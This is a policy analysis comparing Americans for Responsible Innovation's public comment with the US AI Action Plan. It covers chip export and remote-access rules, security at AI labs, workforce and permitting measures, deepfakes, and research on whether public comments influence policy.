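The administration began to allow sales of better chips to China, which neither ARI nor the Plan proposed. About a week before the Plan came out, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, announced that officials would let it resume Chinese sales of the H20, which it had made less powerful to comply with earlier export rules. In January 2026 the government went further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review of licences for the much stronger H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. One condition is that the chips are commercially available in the United States.

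The new policy appeared on 15 January, three days after the House passed the Remote Access Security Act. Representative Huizenga had summed up the case for the Act as "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either". The first half of that sentence was no longer reliably true for the H200, but the argument still held for newer chips.

Smuggling also remained a problem. *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* (Dille, 2026) reported the company's announcement on 30 November, just before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress. Huang told senators on 3 December that he now believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips, according to PBS News's *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Location verification is meant to address smuggling, but the main export rule of late 2026 relies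 on licences, customer checks and reporting, and its official summary includes no requirement to build location checks into chips.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

That rule took effect on 19 November 2026 and closed part of the cloud gap without Senate action. BIS issued it, but according to the agency's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.

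The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts the chips rather than the rental of their computing power. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows that the data centre will supply significant computing power to companies whose headquarters, or ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. An overseas data centre that later takes on such customers needs a licence when it does so. Data centres already serving them have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get one.

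Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, added up across data centres that work as a linked whole. At the conversion rate used for the Framework, that is about 760 advanced chips:

12 ÷ 26.9 × 1,700 ≈ 758.

If the Shenzhen company tried to rent 4,000 chips from a data centre in Malaysia, the data centre would need a licence, even if the rental went through the Singapore subsidiary, because the rule is based on the ultimate parent company. But 40 rentals of 100 chips from unconnected providers could each stay below the threshold. Many fraud operations could also stay below it, and the rule doesn't cover scammers with no connection to the listed countries.

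Data centres, chip factories and exporters must carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including indirect owners. This is a compulsory know-your-customer check, though for a narrower purpose than ARI's.

The rule that formally rescinded the Framework also brought back some of its approach. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Commerce sees a high risk of diversion, now requires a licence, although American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed. Commerce will also watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and may restrict imports from them or downgrade their status in the export control system. ARI had wanted to tie a country's access to chips to how well it policed its cloud companies. Twenty months later the government adopted a version of that idea, aimed at Chinese companies rather than hackers and scammers.

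The Act would still be useful. ARI supported it as a "firm legal foundation", and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier data centre arrangements "contestable". The rule also seems to do little about chips in American data centres, because it requires an export or a transfer abroad. ARI's original complaint was about American intermediaries.

### Securing the labs (8 and 9)

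A rival without enough chips to train a frontier model could steal the weights of a finished one. ARI called frontier labs' defences against foreign state spies "woefully inadequate", citing a letter by two OpenAI whistleblowers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo. The letter is weak evidence for a judgement about every frontier lab, although labs have good reason not to publish their weaknesses.

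In Recommendation 8, ARI proposed that the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and CISA give the labs tools and expertise. ARI thought the labs would probably welcome the help, and suggested contracts as a fallback if they did not.

Under recommendation 9, the intelligence agencies would also offer regular penetration tests, in which a team attacks a company's systems as a real intruder would. The team might start with a stolen employee password and try to reach the weights. The company would then fix the vulnerabilities the team found, with help from the intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement. The tests would be voluntary, except for labs that wanted defence or other sensitive contracts and labs that leased federal sites for their infrastructure.

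Some labs might hesitate to let intelligence agencies into their networks, a possibility ARI did not address. The NSA breaks into computer systems as well as defending them, and a lab would want to know what happens afterwards to the list of weaknesses the agency finds.

The Plan partly adopts Recommendation 8. Its one action on the subject tells the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security, CAISI and intelligence bodies to collaborate with leading AI developers so that companies can protect their innovations from hackers, insiders and other threats. The NSA and CISA are part of these departments, so the right agencies are involved. The Plan is also more explicit than ARI about insiders. But "collaborate" could mean anything from joint defence to an occasional meeting, and the Plan does not promise tools or mention contracts.

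The Plan does not include Recommendation 9. Its closest measure is a hackathon in which academics would look for weaknesses in AI systems, rather than try to break into the companies that built them. The Plan also opens federal land to data centres, the situation in which ARI wanted compulsory tests. Its security condition there is instead that the AI computing equipment must be built on American products and the supporting energy and telecommunications systems must be free of technology from foreign adversaries.

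The Plan is stricter than the comment on one point, because it calls for new technical standards for high-security data centres that can resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors". ARI asked for assistance and testing but did not propose a written security standard. Without one, a penetration test can find faults, but the government has no agreed way to decide whether a lab is secure enough for a sensitive contract. However, the Plan's standards are meant for data centres that serve the military and intelligence agencies. If a company keeps a copy of the same model weights in an ordinary commercial data centre, a thief can steal them from there.

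The Framework had included some protection for weights. It placed export controls on the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers do not publish the weights, starting with models trained using at least 10^26 operations. ARI did not mention this when it argued for keeping the Framework. The controls would have restricted where a company could send its weights, but they would not have stopped someone from stealing them. The November 2026 rule deleted the control category for these models, five months after Commerce had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

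Congress has mostly addressed theft by focusing on China rather than on security at the labs. *US senators target China tech loopholes* (IANS, Prokerala, 2026) describes four bills on export controls and espionage that Senators Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced in August 2026. One would require an annual assessment of China's AI capabilities, including its attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly. The assessment would help Congress understand the threat, but the bill would not require any lab to improve its defences.

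## The other fourteen recommendations, and whether the comment influenced the Plan

Recommendations 10 to 19 and 23 to 26 cover research, fraud and privacy, training, construction and government hiring. The Plan adopts three, partly adopts seven and leaves out four.

| No. | ARI's request | The Plan | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Money for AI drug discovery; more capacity to evaluate new drugs | Automated laboratories for biology and other fields | Partly adopted |
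| 11 | AI tools for medical research, and training in their use | The same laboratories; no training for medical researchers | Partly adopted |
| 12 | Supervised trials of medical AI in federal health systems | Supervised trials of AI in many industries | Partly adopted |
| 13 | Research on substitutes for rare-earth elements | Automated laboratories for materials science | Partly adopted |
| 14 | Research on batteries and electrical materials | The same laboratories; upgraded power lines | Partly adopted |
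| 15 | A Justice Department unit for AI scams on the elderly | Nothing | Absent |
| 16 | A right to sue over sexual deepfakes; research on detection | Work on detecting faked evidence in court | Partly adopted |
| 17 | A bipartisan privacy law | Nothing | Absent |
| 18 | Vocational training for an economy with AI | Apprenticeships, retraining and courses designed with employers | Adopted |
| 19 | AI training for federal staff | AI tools and training for all staff who could benefit | Adopted |
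| 23 | Faster permits for AI infrastructure | Exemptions from environmental review and faster procedures | Adopted |
| 24 | White House talks with states and cities on permits | Nothing | Absent |
| 25 | AI experts in every agency, at competitive salaries | Priority for recruiting AI researchers; staff exchanges | Partly adopted |
| 26 | Protection of AI staff from layoffs | Nothing | Absent |

### Training, permits and research

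Vocational training is one of the areas where the Plan most closely matches ARI's comment. ARI wanted the Department of Labor to invest in training for jobs that AI will create or cannot easily replace, and to pilot programmes that companies help to design and fund. The Plan calls for training that employers develop with course providers, more apprenticeships, and pilots for retraining workers whose jobs AI displaces. But ARI listed home health and hospitality alongside the building trades, while the Plan's apprenticeships are for electricians, air-conditioning technicians and others who build and run AI infrastructure. A displaced office worker in a town without a data centre would therefore depend mostly on the retraining pilots.

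ARI suggested that each agency's chief AI officer invite proposals for better training of federal staff. The White House instead required agencies to ensure, as far as practicable, that every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models has access to them and knows how to use them.

The Plan is more detailed than the comment on permits. Federal agencies normally have to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. The Plan would create "categorical exclusions", which let classes of data centre work skip the detailed study because such work does not usually do significant harm. It would also put more data centre projects through an existing fast-track process and open federal land to them. ARI had also asked for faster permits for power lines and for factories that make data centre equipment. The Plan's permitting section mentions neither, but its general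 instruction to streamline or reduce environmental rules could help both.

The research recommendations did less well. Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that chronic diseases cost the country about $4 trillion a year, and that cures could save Medicare trillions. It noted that a drug designed from start to finish with AI had passed a mid-stage clinical trial in 2024. It wanted the National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund such work and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to prepare for more trials.

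The Plan's main proposal here is to invest in automated laboratories that scientists can use over the internet. This is sensible, because AI could suggest thousands of molecules that would then need testing. But the Plan does not direct the laboratories towards drugs, rare-earth substitutes or batteries. Its only role for NIH is to help explore a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal land, and it does not expand the FDA's capacity to evaluate drugs. A stricter grader could mark recommendations 10, 13 and 14 as absent.

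ARI also oversold the case for battery research. It compared today's lithium-ion batteries, at about 270 watt-hours per kilogram, with a theoretical 11,000 for lithium-air. The 11,000 figure includes the weight of the lithium but not of the oxygen the battery takes in as it discharges. With the oxygen included, the theoretical limit is about 3,500, still 13 times today's level. A finished battery would fall well short of that limit.

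ARI proposed regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials under relaxed rules) for medical AI in the Department of Veterans Affairs and other federal health systems. The Plan includes sandboxes for many industries, with the FDA among the regulators involved, but has no role for Veterans Affairs. Trials would have been easier to start under ARI's version, because the government runs those health systems and wouldn't need to find a willing partner.

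The Plan prioritizes hiring AI researchers, but not the export control and law enforcement staff whom ARI also wanted, and it doesn't mention salaries. It would let agencies lend each other AI specialists, but that doesn't help if the specialists have been laid off, which was ARI's concern in recommendation 26.

### Deepfakes, fraud and privacy

ARI's comment praised the administration for supporting the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual deepfakes of people without their consent. The act became law before the Plan came out, and the Plan mentions it as something President Trump had already done, so this is not a case of the Plan adopting ARI's advice. ARI's new request was that the administration support the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. The Plan does not mention that bill.

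The Plan's own measures on deepfakes are about courts, where a judge may have to decide whether to admit a possibly fake recording of a defendant confessing. The Plan directs the Justice Department to issue guidance on a possible standard for such evidence, and NIST to consider turning its programme for evaluating deepfake detectors into a formal guideline. The NIST work overlaps with ARI's request for research on detection, so recommendation 16 counts as partly adopted. The rest of the Plan's deepfake measures do little for victims of fake nude images, such as students whose classmates share them.

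The Plan gives the Justice Department no task on scams against the elderly. It also omits the privacy law, and the IAPP explains that the Plan did not include legislative priorities. This also explains why the DEFIANCE Act and the Remote Access Security Act are missing.

### Funding for states with AI laws

The Plan says a good deal about state AI laws, which ARI's comment did not discuss. ARI mentioned states only as partners in training and permitting, and in recommendation 24 it asked the White House to bring states and industry together to find "mutually acceptable" reforms.

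The Plan instead directs the White House budget office to work with agencies that award AI-related discretionary funding, meaning money they have some freedom in awarding. The agencies should consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if the state's rules may make it less effective. For example, if a state wanted a federal grant to introduce AI in its clinics but its own law required a two-year audit first, an agency could cut the grant because the money would achieve little in the meantime. The Plan also says that the federal government should not interfere with "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation, but it does not say who decides which laws are prudent.

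Congress had recently failed to pass a moratorium on state AI regulation, and the IAPP saw the funding provision as an attempt to get as close to one as possible without legislation. It was unclear whether any existing programme would be affected. ARI objected the day the Plan was released. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* called the provision a directive to "disallow" AI-related funding for states with AI regulations, and said ARI opposed such proposals unless there were adequate federal safeguards. "Disallow" overstates the provision, which is an instruction to consider a state's rules and limit funding in some cases.

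Dean Ball, who wrote most of the Plan while at OSTP, defended the provision after leaving the government. In *Navigating AI Policy* (2025), a podcast by Frazier, Rozenshtein and Ball, he said it was narrow, was aimed mainly at the most heavily regulatory state bills, and had nothing to do with deepfake laws. He distinguished it from the federal law overriding state rules that the president called for in the speech announcing the Plan. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to assess whether they could attach conditions about state AI laws to their discretionary grants.

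### ARI's list of shared proposals

The Plan's footnotes cite laws, executive orders, government papers and a speech by the vice president, but no public comments, so any argument that ARI influenced the Plan has to rest on similarities between the documents and on what the people involved have said.

MacKenzie listed seven proposals in the Plan that ARI had "shared" with the administration. The press release doesn't claim that ARI's advice caused any of them, and ARI may have shared some of them outside the comment. Three of the seven closely match recommendations in the comment: evaluating models for national security risks, investing in biosecurity, and helping workers adapt.

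Two other recommendations match the Plan only in their general subject. ARI and the White House both wanted stronger export controls, but ARI mainly asked the government to keep the AI Diffusion Framework, which it dropped. ARI's proposals on synthetic media were meant mostly to help victims of sexual deepfakes, while the Plan's were meant mostly to help judges.

The last two are weaker still. MacKenzie listed "federal capacity for AI incident response", but the Plan's measures under that name are not the reporting channel for labs that the comment requested. The list also includes research on control and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model and why it produces a given output. The comment never mentions interpretability. It says that AI should stay under human control and asks for research on reliability. Interpretability research could serve both aims, but the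 comment falls far short of proposing the Plan's programme.

Carson's assessment in the same press release was more careful than the list. He said the Plan increased oversight of AI while keeping "a hands-off approach to hard and fast regulations".

### What other commenters asked for

A close match between the comment and the Plan is weak evidence of influence if hundreds of others wanted the same thing. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank with AI proposals of its own, used AI to build a searchable database of the comments. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) identified 721 submissions from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations. ARI's 26 recommendations, by its numbering, would be about half a percent of that total.

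IFP counted 1,129 recommendations on infrastructure, 662 on talent and education, 605 on gathering evidence of AI risks and 194 on export controls. A recommendation could fall under more than one topic. Common themes included faster permits, retraining for displaced workers, AI talent for the government and a well-funded AISI, all of which ARI also wanted. IFP did not publish a count for each theme, so the figures are only a rough guide to how many organisations agreed with ARI. For example, most of the 194 export-control recommendations were for stronger or more effective controls, but many commenters wanted to reduce the burden on American companies.

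The database also shows that the Plan contains popular ideas that ARI left out of its comment, such as location checks on chips, exclusions from environmental review and funding for interpretability. But popularity was not enough to get a proposal adopted, since incident reporting and customer checks for cloud companies were also common requests and the Plan has neither.

An unusual idea appearing in both documents would be better evidence of influence. ARI had several fairly distinctive ideas, none of which is in the Plan: a weapons-knowledge test for federal contractors, chip limits that depend on a country's cloud customer checks, whistleblower protection modelled on the nuclear industry's, and trials of medical AI in veterans' hospitals.

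Some of the matches also have earlier sources within the administration. The Plan's section on permits builds on an energy emergency that President Trump declared on 20 January 2025 and an energy council he created on 14 February, both before ARI's comment.

### Three studies of the comments

In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) read 45 submissions closely, but not ARI's, and used a language model to classify the full set. They found that industry mostly wanted American leadership, investment in infrastructure and light regulation, while civil society put more weight on trust, safety and accountability. The study came out in June, before the Plan, so it cannot show whom the White House listened to. It does show that ARI and much richer organisations asked for the same thing on infrastructure.

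The IAPP compared the Plan with the comments from organisations. It found that the Plan's actions on training, data centres and energy, and cooperation between government and industry reflected major trends in the comments, while the campaign against "woke AI" seemed to come from the administration itself. The Plan also went further than the commenters on export controls. It omitted three common requests: guidance on copyright, a federal privacy law, and guardrails for high-risk uses of AI.

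ARI's results follow this pattern closely. It did well on training and data centres, which many others also supported, but failed on privacy, as many others did. But the IAPP's review does not explain how its staff coded the comments or how many organisations made a "significant trend", so nobody can repeat the analysis.

*Whose Voice Counts?* (Karakanta, Christiansen and colleagues, 2026) used a more systematic method, topic modelling, in which software finds words that tend to occur together, such as "grid", "power" and "transmission", and treats each cluster as a topic. It compared the topics in the Plan with those raised by companies, academics and individuals, and found that the Plan mostly reflected the private sector's concerns about security, policy and development. Individuals wrote more about how AI would affect their lives, and the Plan reflected those concerns less.

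This method is much better for identifying what people wrote about than what they wanted. A company asking for looser export controls and a nonprofit asking for tighter ones would use many of the same words. Where there is an overlap, the White House may have listened to companies, or it may have agreed with them from the start. NITRD expressed concern for "private sector AI innovation" when it described the request for comments, which makes the second explanation plausible.

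### What research on federal rules can add

Political scientists have studied the influence of comments for decades, mostly in rulemaking, where an agency publishes a draft regulation, invites comments and then issues a final version. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Early studies found little sign that business had disproportionate influence. Later work by Susan Webb Yackee and others used more data and found that agencies respond to comments and that well-resourced groups, especially businesses, have more effect on final rules.

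A 2026 study by Alexander Love suggests that a mention is weak evidence of a comment's influence. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that in about two-thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, the agency did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject. Love argues that they do this because they want a record that will stand up in court.

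ARI's comment has some of the qualities that seem to help comments influence rulemaking. In a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency officials, respondents said they valued data and technical recommendations. ARI supplied 40 footnotes and usually named the agency that should act. But findings about rulemaking don't apply well to the Plan.

The first is legal. An agency making a rule must consider the comments it receives, but the Plan was an advisory document, and OSTP did not have to explain what it had accepted or rejected. The second concerns evidence. Researchers can compare a draft rule with the final version to see what changed after the comments arrived, but OSTP published no draft of the Plan. Tran and colleagues had a similar problem with the 40 requests for comments on AI they studied. Many had not led to a regulation, and the researchers could not test whether the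 comments had any influence.

### How the drafters used the comments

The best available evidence is Ball's account. In *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, a Statecraft interview from soon after he left in August 2025, he said many of the comments were "very helpful" and a smaller number "extremely useful". His example was specific advice on powering data centres, which helped him learn the subject quickly. ARI's comment has little advice of that kind. Its infrastructure proposals take up two short paragraphs and are mostly about permits.

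Ball also said he had done most of his research for the Plan before joining the White House. In November 2024, four months before ARI filed its comment, he had published a roadmap for how a Trump administration could take AI safety seriously. ARI and Ball may well have reached similar conclusions separately, particularly on testing, where the comment and the Plan are closest.

The comments had little time to change Ball's mind. By late April, about six weeks after the deadline, the draft was roughly 75% similar to the final version. Ball spent the following months working through the details with the agencies. ARI's more detailed paper on DNA screening came out only two weeks before the Plan and was probably too late to make much difference.

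Money was another constraint. Ball told Frazier and colleagues that the Plan concentrated on what agencies could already do and did not explicitly call for moving funds between their budgets. That would explain why ARI's requests for research funding did worse than its requests on training and permits, which agencies could start acting on with their existing powers.

Ball did not mention ARI in either interview. This is weak evidence that the comment had no influence, since he named hardly any commenters, and a drafter may forget where an idea came from or prefer to think of it as his own. He said that OSTP had turned down "a lot of great ideas" from the comments to keep the Plan short and focused, so ARI's more distinctive ideas may have been read and left out for reasons unrelated to their merits.
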